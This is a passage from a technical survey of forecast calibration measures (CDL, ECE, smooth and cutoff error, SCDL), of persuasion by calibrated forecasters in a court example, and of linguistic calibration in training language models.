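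CDL equals the largest swap regret of any user, because the class of all bounded losses includes users with duplicate actions. Suppose the user with a threshold just under 0.4 owns two identical umbrellas and takes the red one at 0.4 and the blue one at 0.6. A swap rule can then replace only the red one, which saves the full 1/6. This is consistent with the earlier finding that no two-action user has swap regret with C, because the second umbrella gives this user a third action.

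### How CDL relates to the expected calibration error

Hu and Wu show that

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{CDL}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

The lower bound comes from the user with squared loss, who could reduce their loss by the mean squared gap between forecast and frequency. This is at least the square of the mean gap.

For the upper bound, suppose the forecast probability of rain is off by $g$. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so this error changes an action's expected loss by at most $g$. The action that looks best under the forecast may therefore have an expected loss up to $g$ higher than the forecast implies, and the truly best action may have one up to $g$ lower. Choosing the wrong action raises the user's expected loss by at most $2g$, and averaging this bound over days gives twice the ECE.

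Both bounds can be nearly exact. If the forecast is always just under 0.5 and it rains on 60% of days, the ECE is about 0.1. The umbrella user leaves the umbrella at home and loses 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the difference of 0.2 is twice the ECE. For the lower bound, suppose a forecaster uses 100 evenly spaced forecasts equally often and each is 0.01 too high. The ECE is 0.01, but the CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008. A two-action user takes the wrong action only if their threshold falls between a forecast and its true frequency, which can happen for at most two of the 100 forecasts.

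So the same ECE can correspond to very different amounts of harm. Miscalibration does the most harm when the forecasts cluster near some user's decision threshold, and little when they are spread out.

### Forecasting one day at a time

This difference lets a forecaster reduce CDL faster than ECE. In the standard setting, the service forecasts one day at a time for $T$ days, knowing only the past, while an adversary chooses the weather. The service must randomise, because otherwise the adversary could make it dry whenever the forecast is above 0.5 and rainy whenever it isn't, which gives an ECE of at least 0.5.

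Suppose that over 10,000 days the service uses 100 different forecasts, each on 100 days. Chance can make the observed frequency differ from each forecast by about $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so the ECE is about 0.1. The umbrella user takes the wrong action only when the forecast and the frequency are on opposite sides of 0.5, which is possible for about 20 of the 100 forecasts. Even if all 20 are wrong in the harmful direction, this user loses only 0.02 a day on average. In general, with $\sqrt{T}$ forecasts, the ECE is about $T^{-1/4}$ but the CDL is only about $T^{-1/2}$. Using fewer forecasts lowers the ECE because each recurs more often, but it also makes the rounding coarser, and the best compromise of this kind gives an ECE of about $T^{-1/3}$.

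Hu and Wu turn this into an algorithm with about $\sqrt{T}/\log T$ possible forecasts. It keeps a tally of how far each forecast has been too high or too low. Each morning it weights the forecasts by their tallies, finds a probability distribution over them that makes the expected weighted error negligible whether or not it rains, and draws that day's forecast from this distribution. Its CDL is at most of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. An earlier method by Roth and Shi gave each user a similar guarantee on swap regret, but the guarantee weakened in proportion to the number of actions the user had.

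| Error, averaged over $T$ days | Best known guarantee | Limit for any forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | $T^{-0.337}$ | $T^{-0.456}$ |
| CDL | $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| U-calibration | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Smooth calibration error | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |

The $1/\sqrt{T}$ limit for CDL holds even without an adversary. If a fair coin decides the weather, the number of rainy days typically differs from $T/2$ by about $\sqrt{T}$, and in hindsight some user could have exploited the difference.

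CDL's advantage appears only in the long run. After 10,000 days, or 27 years of daily forecasts, $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ is about 0.09, and so is $2T^{-1/3}$, the bound on CDL that follows from controlling ECE. Both figures leave out the constant factors in the rates.

Progress on ECE has been much slower. Foster and Vohra's rate of $T^{-1/3}$, from the 1990s, remained the best known for over two decades, until Yuval Dagan and colleagues improved the exponent by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026) give the first explicit figure in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, whose title refers to total rather than average error. Ignoring constants, their exponent cuts the time needed to reach an ECE of 0.01 from a million days to about 860,000. Their proof, like that of Dagan and colleagues, reduces forecasting to a board game. One player picks an empty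 cell in a row, and the other marks it plus or minus. The second player may also erase minuses to the left and pluses to the right, and tries to leave as few signs as possible. The signs represent errors that the forecaster hasn't yet cancelled. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that also beats the old rate, and reports the best known lower bound on ECE, $T^{-0.456}$. Since that bound is above $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ for large $T$, no algorithm can make ECE fall as fast as CDL.

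Later work on U-calibration has concentrated on users who could do better than the worst case. In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) consider a place where it never rains. On each of roughly the first $\sqrt{T}$ days, the algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues has at least a 12% chance of forecasting rain with certainty. The total regret of a user with squared loss is therefore of order $\sqrt{T}$, although forecasting the past average would have kept it to order $\log T$. Frongillo and colleagues instead add noise to the past average, with a variance of about $1/t$ on day $t$. These variances add up to only about $\log T$, so the regret under squared loss stays of order $\log T$, and the noise still protects threshold users from sequences like the alternating weather. Their full algorithm gives regret of order $\log T$ for every smooth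 loss and about $\sqrt{T}$ for every other bounded loss.

The measures differ more sharply when there are more than two outcomes. For $K$ outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues obtain an average regret of order $K/\sqrt{T}$, which later work improved to $\sqrt{K/T}$. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reports that, with many outcomes, the number of rounds needed to reach an ECE of $\varepsilon$ can grow exponentially in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Hu and Wu's rate for CDL applies only to yes-or-no events.

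### Why an auditor can't measure CDL from a sample

So far the auditor has measured CDL only on the year's record. Usually that record is a sample, and the auditor wants to know how the forecaster will perform on future cases. Bairaktari and colleagues show that the CDL measured on a sample can be far above the true CDL. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and it rains with exactly the stated probability. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so the true CDL is zero. But in any finite sample every forecast is different. Each occurs on only one day, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and recalibrating it means replacing it with that day's weather. For the user with squared loss, this would reduce the loss by $(p-y)^2$ each day, which is at least $(1/3)^2=1/9$. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9, and on average at least 0.24, however many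 days the auditor collects.

Suppose a measure of calibration error is always at least as large as the swap regret of every user with bounded losses who trusts the forecasts. The sample is itself a collection of forecasts and outcomes, so the measure must be at least 1/9 on it and therefore can't shrink to zero as the sample from this calibrated forecaster grows.

A better calculation on the same data wouldn't make CDL easy to estimate, for the same reason that full calibration is hard to test with many classes. Until some forecast appears twice, the data can't distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one whose CDL is large because each possible forecast always comes with the same weather. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that both ECE and CDL are inefficient to estimate from forecasts and outcomes alone.

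The difficulty comes from forecasts that rarely repeat. If a service forecasts only in multiples of 10%, the auditor has many days of data for each forecast, and the observed frequencies become stable. Machine-learning models, however, usually give probabilities with many decimal places.

### Limiting the corrections

One way out is to consider fewer ways of correcting the forecasts. The cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the largest total error over any interval of forecasts:

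$$\mathrm{Cutoff}=\max_{a\le b}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,\mathbf{1}(a\le p\le b)\big]\Big|.$$

An auditor can estimate this measure to within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ from $T$ cases. It puts an upper bound on how much users could gain from monotone corrections, which never reverse the order of two forecasts. This includes correcting a forecaster whose predictions are always too high.

The cutoff error can be small even when every forecast is far off, if the errors alternate in sign. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 different forecasts between 1/3 and 2/3 equally often, and they are alternately too high and too low by 1/3. In any interval, neighbouring errors cancel and at most one is left over, so the cutoff error is about 0.003. Yet a user with squared loss could reduce their average loss by 1/9 by correcting each forecast. A small cutoff error does limit the harm to a user with few actions, because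 swap regret is at most of the order of the cutoff error times the number of actions.

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that if the measure is raised to a power to give a bound for every user, the exponent must be at most 2/3, even if users may respond to forecasts in some other way. The estimation error is then at least of order $T^{-1/3}$. They credit ChatGPT Pro with finding both the exponent and the proof.

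### Changing how users respond

The impossibility result assumes that users act on the exact forecast. If they first round it, say, down to the nearest multiple of 0.1, the auditor needs to check only the rounded forecasts. Every user's swap regret is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts. With $m$ bins, rounding contributes an error of about $1/m$ and sampling about $\sqrt{m/T}$. These errors balance at $m\approx T^{1/3}$, or ten bins for 1,000 cases, which gives an error of order $T^{-1/3}$. Adding random noise of a similar size to the forecasts works equally well in theory, and avoids sudden jumps when a forecast crosses the edge of a bin.

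The smooth calibration error starts from a different requirement, that a small change in the forecasts should change the measure only slightly. It weights the errors by a function $w$ that lies between $-1$ and 1 and changes no faster than its argument:

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(p)\,(y-p)\big].$$

Smooth calibration error is, up to a constant factor, a form of distance to the nearest calibrated forecasts. An auditor can estimate it to within about $1/\sqrt{T}$, but people who act on the forecasts as they stand can still do badly when it is low. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who says 50.01% on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. The smooth error is tiny because these forecasts are only 0.01 percentage points from a calibrated 50%, yet a user who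 carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day.

Users can remedy this by adding noise to the forecasts before they act. If the umbrella user shifts each forecast by a random amount of up to one percentage point, the shifted forecast is on the wrong side of 50% on about 50.5% of days, which is nearly as good as following the constant forecast. When the forecasts are at distance $\varepsilon$ from calibration, noise of size $\sigma$ leads to an error of order $\sigma+\varepsilon/\sigma$. The best choice, $\sigma=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, gives an ECE and a CDL of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

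Hartline and colleagues prove that no way of processing the forecasts does better in general. Bairaktari and colleagues simplify the argument to a comparison of two forecasters. One forecasts a 0.4 or 0.6 chance of rain equally often, and it rains on half the days after each forecast. The other always forecasts 0.4, and it rains on 39% of days. Both have a smooth error of 0.01. A user whose threshold is 0.47 should act on a forecast of 0.4 from the first forecaster but not from the second, and cannot tell from the smooth error which forecaster they have.

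The square root worsens the rates for both the auditor and the forecaster. Estimating $\sqrt{\mathrm{smCE}}$ from $T$ cases can leave an error of order $T^{-1/4}$. In sequential forecasting, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) gives a lower bound matching the known $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for the smooth error. A service that aims only for smooth calibration and then adds noise can therefore guarantee users a rate of about $T^{-1/4}$, much slower than the rate Hu and Wu achieve by controlling CDL directly.

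### Soft-binned calibration decision loss

Bairaktari and colleagues combine rounding with CDL. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), first rounds each forecast to a neighbouring multiple of $1/m$, up or down at random, with the chances set so that the average stays the same. A forecast of 0.4 on a grid of sixteenths becomes 6/16 with probability 0.6 and 7/16 with probability 0.4. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of cases that land on $j/m$ and $q_j$ the frequency of the event among them. Then

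$$\mathrm{SCDL}_m=\max_i\Big[\sum_{j\le i}\pi_j\Big(q_j-\frac{i+1}{m}\Big)_+ +\sum_{j>i}\pi_j\Big(\frac{i}{m}-q_j\Big)_+\Big],$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Each $i$ stands for users with a threshold between $i/m$ and $(i+1)/m$. The first sum covers cases in which they didn't act but should have, and the second covers cases in which they acted but shouldn't have. The formula ignores errors too small to distinguish from rounding, so a calibrated forecaster scores zero.

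A finer grid reveals more miscalibration but leaves fewer cases at each point. SCDL therefore uses the number of grid steps $m$, among the powers of two, that minimizes the larger of $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$ and $1/m$. For C, $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$ is 0.02 with 8 steps, 0.056 with 16 and 0.072 with 32. The best choice is 16 steps, so C's SCDL is 1/16.

Suppose a user knows that the SCDL is at most $\alpha$. They can round each forecast at random to a grid with a step between $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$, then take the best response to the rounded forecast. Their swap regret is then at most $4\alpha$, for any loss and any number of actions. For C this bound is 0.25. The drawback is that the rounding is random, so two cases with the same forecast can lead to different actions.

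With $T$ cases, the estimation error for a calibrated forecaster is at most of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ because, as in Hu and Wu's algorithm, sampling errors matter only at grid points near a user's threshold. Miscalibration adds an error that grows with the number of grid steps, but the grid is chosen to have fewer steps when the SCDL is large. The bound for miscalibrated forecasters is therefore only slightly weaker, of order $(\log T)^{3/2}/\sqrt{T}$. No measure that protects every user in this way can have an error below order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

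| Measure | Corrections covered | What users do | Estimation error, calibrated forecaster | Value for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | All | Trust the forecast | Doesn't shrink | 0.20 |
| Cutoff error | Monotone | Trust the forecast | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.10 |
| Twice the binned ECE | All | Round it | $T^{-1/3}$ | 0.40 (ten bins) |
| Square root of smooth error | All | Add noise | $T^{-1/4}$ | 0.14 |
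| SCDL | All | Round it at random | $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.06 |

The values for C aren't on a common scale, because each measure has to be multiplied by a different factor to give a limit on regret. The rates are also a poor guide to small samples. With 1,000 cases, $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ is 0.22 and $T^{-1/3}$ is 0.10, so the logarithm outweighs the better exponent unless the constants differ.

Experiments give a more direct comparison at this size. Bairaktari and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 500 simulated cases and estimated each measure from 1,000 more. As a parameter $\alpha$, unrelated to the bound above, went from 0 to 1, the true probabilities changed from a straight line to a U-shaped curve, which the model can't represent.

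| Mean ± standard deviation | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.8$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth error | 0.021 ± 0.014 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.027 ± 0.016 | 0.025 ± 0.016 |
| Cutoff error | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 0.068 ± 0.016 | 0.110 ± 0.016 | 0.136 ± 0.015 |
| Binned ECE | 0.043 ± 0.011 | 0.117 ± 0.015 | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.064 ± 0.065 |
| SCDL | 0.016 ± 0.003 | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 0.080 ± 0.014 | 0.076 ± 0.034 |

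SCDL varied least in three of the four settings, partly because its values tend to be smaller. Relative to their means, the cutoff error varied less than SCDL at 0.8 and 1, and the binned ECE varied less than SCDL at 0.5.

They then took one user with a threshold of 0.35 and checked how well each measure tracked this user's swap regret over 200 random values of $\alpha$. For the fitted model, every measure except the smooth error tracked it well. When they reversed the model's predictions, so that no monotone correction could repair them, the cutoff error no longer correlated with regret, SCDL correlated moderately, and the binned ECE still correlated highly. The user didn't round the forecasts, which made the test harder on SCDL than its guarantee requires. Still, an auditor interested in such a user would have learned more from the binned ECE.

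### A perfect score for the base-rate forecaster

Forecaster A has a U-calibration error of zero because A's forecast is the benchmark. A's CDL is also zero, since recalibration would change nothing, and so is every other measure in the comparison above. An auditor who ranked forecasters by CDL would put A ahead of C, although no user with a bounded loss does better with A than with C. U-calibration doesn't penalise C, but it gives A, B and C the same error of zero. It can't reward C with a lower error because a user whose loss is the same whatever happens has no regret, so the maximum regret over users is never below zero.

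The auditor's number is therefore an upper bound on the harm from taking the forecasts at face value. Readers also need a measure of how useful the forecasts are, such as a proper score.

Hartline and colleagues face the same problem in repairing a whole batch of forecasts. Replacing every forecast with the overall average would make the batch nearly calibrated but useless. They therefore require that no user do much worse with the repaired forecasts than with any calibrated forecasts close to the originals. If the originals are within $\varepsilon$ of informative calibrated forecasts, such as B's, the overall average fails this test, because users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 would lose the benefit of knowing which days are wetter. Adding noise to the original forecasts passes the test with a loss of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and no other repair has a better guarantee.

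## Calibrated forecasters that choose how much to reveal

Some forecasters, unlike those discussed so far, have a stake in what users do with their forecasts. For example, a financial analyst may earn a commission when clients buy a certain asset, and a prosecutor may want a judge to convict. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how someone in this position can change a rational person's decisions without stating a false probability.

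### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge loses 1 for every wrong verdict and therefore convicts when the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. The prosecutor, who wants a conviction every time, designs an investigation and must by law report its full result. A forecaster who wants convictions and knows who is guilty would have the same effect by giving the judge a probability for each defendant.

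Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The forecaster assigns 0.5 to all the guilty defendants and to 30 randomly chosen innocent ones, and 0 to the other 40. Half the defendants with a forecast of 0.5 are guilty, and none of those with a forecast of 0 are, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The judge convicts the 60 defendants with a forecast of 0.5, and 70 of the 100 verdicts are right. Without any forecast, the judge would acquit everyone and also be right 70 times.

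| Forecasts | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 60% | 70% | 0.15 |
| 1 for the guilty, 0 for the innocent | 30% | 100% | 0 |

The judge has no regret, because acquitting the 60 would also have led to 30 mistakes. The ECE and the CDL are both zero. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities must match the observed frequencies, but the forecaster can still give the same probability to cases that it knows to be different, as this one deliberately does.

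No calibrated forecaster could get more than 60% convictions, since at least half the people this judge convicts must be guilty. If the judge strictly preferred to convict, the forecaster could add more innocent people to the convicted group, so the best strategy leaves the judge indifferent. The result doesn't depend on how the judge breaks this tie, because a forecaster who said 0.51 instead of 0.5 would still get nearly 59% convictions. About 71% of verdicts would then be right.

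The coarse forecasts have a lower squared error than the base rate, so they contain information, but it doesn't help this judge. It would help a detective who loses 0.2 by continuing to investigate a suspect, or 1 by dropping a guilty one. With the base rate, the detective would investigate everyone and lose 0.2 per suspect. With the coarse forecasts, the average loss falls to 0.12. A forecaster who wanted acquittals would report the base rate, because the judge would then acquit everyone. Forecaster A might therefore give a constant forecast either to influence the judge or because it has no other information.

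The forecaster has to know the judge's threshold. If judges' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each case goes to a random judge, a forecast of $p$ leads to conviction with probability $p$. Calibrated forecasts average 0.3, so the conviction rate is 30% whatever the forecaster reveals. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general results imply that the forecaster would do best to reveal everything if higher thresholds were more common, and nothing if lower ones were.

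### What a calibration test allows

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort the result of the investigation. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) replace this assumption with a calibration test. Each day the user compares past forecasts with outcomes. As long as the forecasts are calibrated, within a tolerance that shrinks over time, the user believes them. Otherwise the forecaster incurs a penalty.

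They prove that, for processes with stable long-run behaviour, calibration allows exactly those forecasts that result from merging cases with different true probabilities. For example, if the chance of rain is 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the rest, a forecaster could say 0.6 on two-thirds of the wetter days and a third of the drier ones, and 0.4 otherwise. These are the same numbers as C's, but here they are calibrated. The forecaster couldn't say 0 or 1, because the frequency of rain in any mixture of these days is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the penalty is large enough, the forecaster's highest long-run payoff is the same as if they had to follow a strategy announced in advance.

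Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a good state. The true probability is always 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer while they look for more information. For suitable weights on these two aims, the platform's best forecasts are 15% and 85%. It produces them by swapping the two forecasts in a ninth of cases, giving 85% when the true probability is 5% or 15% when it is 95%.

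Users who ignore calibration and instead learn from experience aren't protected either. Many standard learning algorithms choose whichever action has worked best so far after a given forecast. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, a forecaster uses two forecasts honestly for the first half of the time, then swaps their meanings. Because the user adapts slowly, the forecaster's average payoff is about 2.55, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test.

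### Persuasion with decision calibration

In the standard model of persuasion, both sides know the distribution of cases, such as the share of defendants who are guilty. This assumption is unrealistic when a forecast depends on thousands of measurements. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a forecaster who has only past data and users who need not know the distribution.

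The forecaster sees features $x$ and publishes a prediction $p(x)$ of an outcome $y$ to many users, each with a finite set of actions. The forecaster's payoff depends on the outcome and on what all the users do. The forecaster need not be selfish. A government agency might want its forecasts to lead farmers to grow a variety of crops, and an electricity company might want households to save energy when the grid is under strain.

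Decision calibration replaces the shared knowledge. The version used here requires predictions to be right on average over the cases in which a user takes a given action. If each average is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the predicted and real payoffs of any plan differ by at most $Lm\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the number of actions and $L$ limits how fast payoffs change with the outcome. Comparing two plans doubles the possible error, so a user's swap regret is at most $2Lm\varepsilon$. The same bound applies to users who consider acting on someone else's payoffs, even if they then swap actions too. For the judge, $m=2$ and $L=1$, so if $\varepsilon=0.01$, the regret is at most 0.04.

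Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds nearly the best predictor for the forecaster within a finite class $\mathcal{H}$. In each round, the algorithm picks the predictor with the highest payoff minus penalties for calibration errors, then raises the penalties for the conditions that this predictor violates. The final predictor uses one of the predictors from these rounds, selected at random. With on the order of $\log|\mathcal{H}|/\varepsilon^4$ examples, its payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available under the calibration limit, and its calibration error exceeds that limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The method requires finding the best predictor in the class in every round, which may be hard for complicated classes.

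For a single user, the forecaster also does about as well as one who knows the full distribution and draws on the same class of rules. The court example needs only two rules, one that assigns 0.5 to everyone and one that assigns 0.5 to the guilty and 0 to the innocent. Using the first for a random 3/7 of defendants and the second for the rest gives the strategy that leads the judge to convict 60% of them. A forecaster could thus learn from past cases how to persuade the judge, and decision calibration would guarantee only that the judge has no regret.

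### When some calibration error is allowed

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so users have to tolerate some error. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out how a forecaster should exploit this tolerance when users trust any forecasts whose ECE is at most $\varepsilon$.

In the court example, the forecaster uses the allowance to forecast 0.5 for more innocent defendants. With an ECE of 0.05, 70 out of 100 defendants get this forecast, although only 30 of them are guilty. In general, the judge convicts $60\%$ plus $2\varepsilon$ of defendants, which reaches everyone at $\varepsilon=0.2$. The share of correct verdicts falls to $70\%$ minus $2\varepsilon$, so the judge would now do better to ignore the forecasts and acquit everyone. The resulting regret of $2\varepsilon$ is the largest that Hu and Wu's bound permits.

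Feng and Tang prove that a similar pattern is optimal whenever the forecaster's payoff depends only on the user's action. The lowest forecasts are too low, the highest are too high, and those in between are exactly right, though any of these ranges may be empty. The forecaster uses its allowed error where it gains the most, so a little more error would add the same amount to its payoff at either end. Neural networks often err in the same way, and Feng and Tang suggest that their theorem explains why. The resemblance is weak evidence, since the loss used to train a network depends on the outcome, while the theorem assumes a payoff that doesn't. They acknowledge this limit but conjecture that the result extends to other payoffs.

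They also show that users can gain from a larger allowance. Suppose a shop forecasts rain, and the true chance is 0.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the others. A customer rents an umbrella at a forecast of 0.5 or more, and adds boots at 0.9 or more, which earns the shop ten times as much. If the forecasts must be perfectly calibrated, the shop can never say 0.9, so it says 0.5 every day and always rents out an umbrella. With an allowance of 0.05, it earns the most by saying 0.9 on the wetter days and 0.2 on the drier ones. The customer then rents boots too often but makes the right choice about the umbrella on 80% of days instead of 50%.

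### Paying the forecaster for accuracy

Raising the penalty for miscalibration doesn't prevent coarse forecasts. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) studies a platform that is penalized for giving a customer miscalibrated forecasts. When the penalty is high, the platform can achieve the payoff it would get by committing to a strategy in advance. For the forecaster in court, that payoff is a 60% conviction rate.

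A proper score also penalises coarseness, because it rewards sharpness. Suppose the forecaster gains 1 from each conviction and loses $k(p-y)^2$ on each forecast. Saying 0.5 instead of 0 for an innocent person adds a penalty of $k/4$ and gains a conviction, so honesty is the best strategy only if $k$ is at least 4. If the forecaster must also stay calibrated, every innocent person with a forecast of 0.5 requires a guilty one with the same forecast, which adds another $k/4$ to the penalty. Honesty is then the best strategy for any $k$ above 2. Below 2, the best calibrated strategy is still the one with 60% convictions.

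*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives a general rule for setting such payments, which is to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever they gain from the decision. In one of its examples, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. In the court example, the forecaster would pay back 1 for each conviction, and even a small strictly proper score would then make honesty optimal.

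This requires knowing exactly what a conviction is worth to the forecaster. For a user who knows this only roughly, Boutilier proves limits on how far the forecaster will misreport and how much the user can lose, but can't guarantee honesty. A score that changes more sharply near the user's thresholds tightens these limits. The court would also need to find out eventually who was guilty, as it would for any calibration test.

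### Comparing the forecasts with the evidence

The judge could instead require the forecasts to do at least as well as every rule in a benchmark class, as an omnipredictor must. If the class contains only fixed verdicts, the coarse forecaster passes, because the best fixed verdict, always acquitting, is right 70% of the time. If the class also includes the rule "convict if the fingerprints match", which is right for 90% of the guilty and 90% of the innocent, the coarse forecasts fall short by 0.2. To match this rule, the forecaster can cause at most 10 wrong verdicts per 100 defendants, so they can get the judge to convict at most 40 people, the 30 who are guilty and 10 who are innocent.

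Multicalibration leads to the same result if the groups are the defendants with and without matching fingerprints. Of the 34 with a match, 27 are guilty, so the forecaster can say about 0.79 for all of them. Of the 66 without a match, 3 are guilty, and the forecaster can say 0.5 for those 3 and for 3 innocent defendants. The judge again convicts 40 people, 10 of them wrongly. Under either requirement, the judge does as well as with the fingerprints alone but gains nothing from the forecaster's other information.

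These calculations follow from the definitions, but work on persuasion supports the remedy less than it supports scoring. Feng and Tang propose multicalibration as an extension of their model, and Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honest forecasting optimal. The remedy also assumes that someone other than the forecaster controls the evidence. A prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to run could avoid the ones that would make the benchmark harder to meet.

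### Competing forecasters

Suppose the defence has its own forecaster, who also knows the truth but wants acquittals. When the prosecution's forecaster says 0.5 for 60 defendants, the defence's forecaster can say 0 for the 30 innocent people among them. The judge can safely believe a calibrated forecast of 0, so the conviction rate falls to 30%.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that forecasters with directly opposed interests always have an equilibrium in which they all reveal everything. Any one of them could choose to reveal everything, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so every other equilibrium must give them the same payoffs. In the court example, the conviction rate is therefore 30% in every equilibrium.

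Competition may lead forecasters to reveal everything relevant even if their interests aren't directly opposed. In the model of *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the user chooses which forecaster to rely on, and each wants to be chosen. They offer more and more information until the user has everything relevant, unless their interests are perfectly aligned. Two forecasters who both want only convictions could therefore keep the conviction rate at 60%. However, *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* cites earlier models in which competition reduces disclosure.

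Competitors may also know different things. For example, professors who recommend their own students for the same job know little about the other candidates. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) shows that the user can still make truthful reports an equilibrium by choosing actions partly at random instead of simply best-responding to each forecast.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers AI companies whose models advise a user but reflect the companies' own interests. The user can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned model if the user's payoff is close to a weighted average of the companies' payoffs. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer advising a judge don't meet this condition if they care only about the verdict, because no weighted average of their payoffs depends on whether the defendant is guilty. They would meet it if the prosecutor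 cared only about convicting the guilty and the defence lawyer only about acquitting the innocent, since the judge's payoff is the sum of the two. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result, under a similar condition, to many users with different payoffs when companies can tailor their models to each user.

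## Linguistic calibration: training a model on the forecasts its readers make

A language model usually gives advice in paragraphs rather than as a probability. Someone who asks about a disease gets a page of claims, some firm and some hedged, and has to turn them into probabilities before making a decision. Models often make false claims with complete confidence. Some decline to answer when they lack knowledge, which leaves the user without a list of plausible answers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging such text by the forecasts people make after reading it. A model is linguistically calibrated if those forecasts are calibrated.

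### From a query to a decision

Suppose a doctor gives a model a query $q$ asking for a clinical note about a patient, and the model writes the note $z$. The doctor later uses the note to forecast the answer to a question $x$, such as what the patient's diagnosis is, by assigning a probability to each possible answer. Band and colleagues represent this step by a function $f(x,z)$, called the reader. The doctor then chooses the treatment that is the best response to this forecast.

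The model is linguistically calibrated for this reader if the forecasts are calibrated across questions and texts. In the strongest version, the correct answer $y$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big[y=k \;\big|\; f(x,z)=p\big]=p_k \quad\text{for every forecast } p \text{ and answer } k.$$

Weaker versions of the definition require only classwise or confidence calibration of the reader's forecasts. An earlier definition applied to single claims with a stated confidence, but a long text can bear on many questions, so it has no single confidence and is rarely just right or wrong. The new definition needs only the reader's forecast for each question.

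Users then have the two guarantees of decision calibration. As with the skin-lesion classifier, if the reader's forecasts are fully calibrated, the guarantees hold for every loss. If the forecasts are only confidence calibrated, the guarantees hold just for users who either name an answer or say "I don't know".

The guarantee also depends on the reader. Suppose a model writes "I am fairly sure" before answers that are right 75% of the time. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 75% has calibrated forecasts. Another reader takes it to mean 90%, and loses 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for saying "I don't know". This reader will rely on the model, expecting to lose 0.1 on average, but will actually lose 0.25, and so would do better to say "I don't know".

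### Training on a reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They used another language model, Claude 2, to turn each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic.

In the first stage, Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude merged each set into one paragraph and gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared in the set. If most of the eight paragraphs named the same musical group, for example, the summary gave that group a high probability. Band and colleagues then trained Llama to write such summaries directly, without the eight drafts.

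How often a model repeats a claim is only a rough guide to how likely the claim is to be true. The second stage therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many texts and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward was the log score of the reader's forecast, $\log f(x,z)_y$, where $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability the reader gives to the correct answer.

Asked about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, the finished model gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, for a penalty of $-\ln 0.75\approx 0.29$. Asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, it gave the correct answer, the silencer, only 25%, for a penalty of about 1.39. A comparison model trained for correctness answered a machine gun, without hedging. A reader of that text gives the silencer zero probability. Training replaced such zeros with 0.0001, so the penalty would be about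 9.2.

The log score is proper, so correcting any miscalibration raises the average reward, but training that stops short of the optimum is not guaranteed to produce calibrated forecasts. Band and colleagues rely on experience with classifiers, where training on the log score usually gives approximate confidence calibration.

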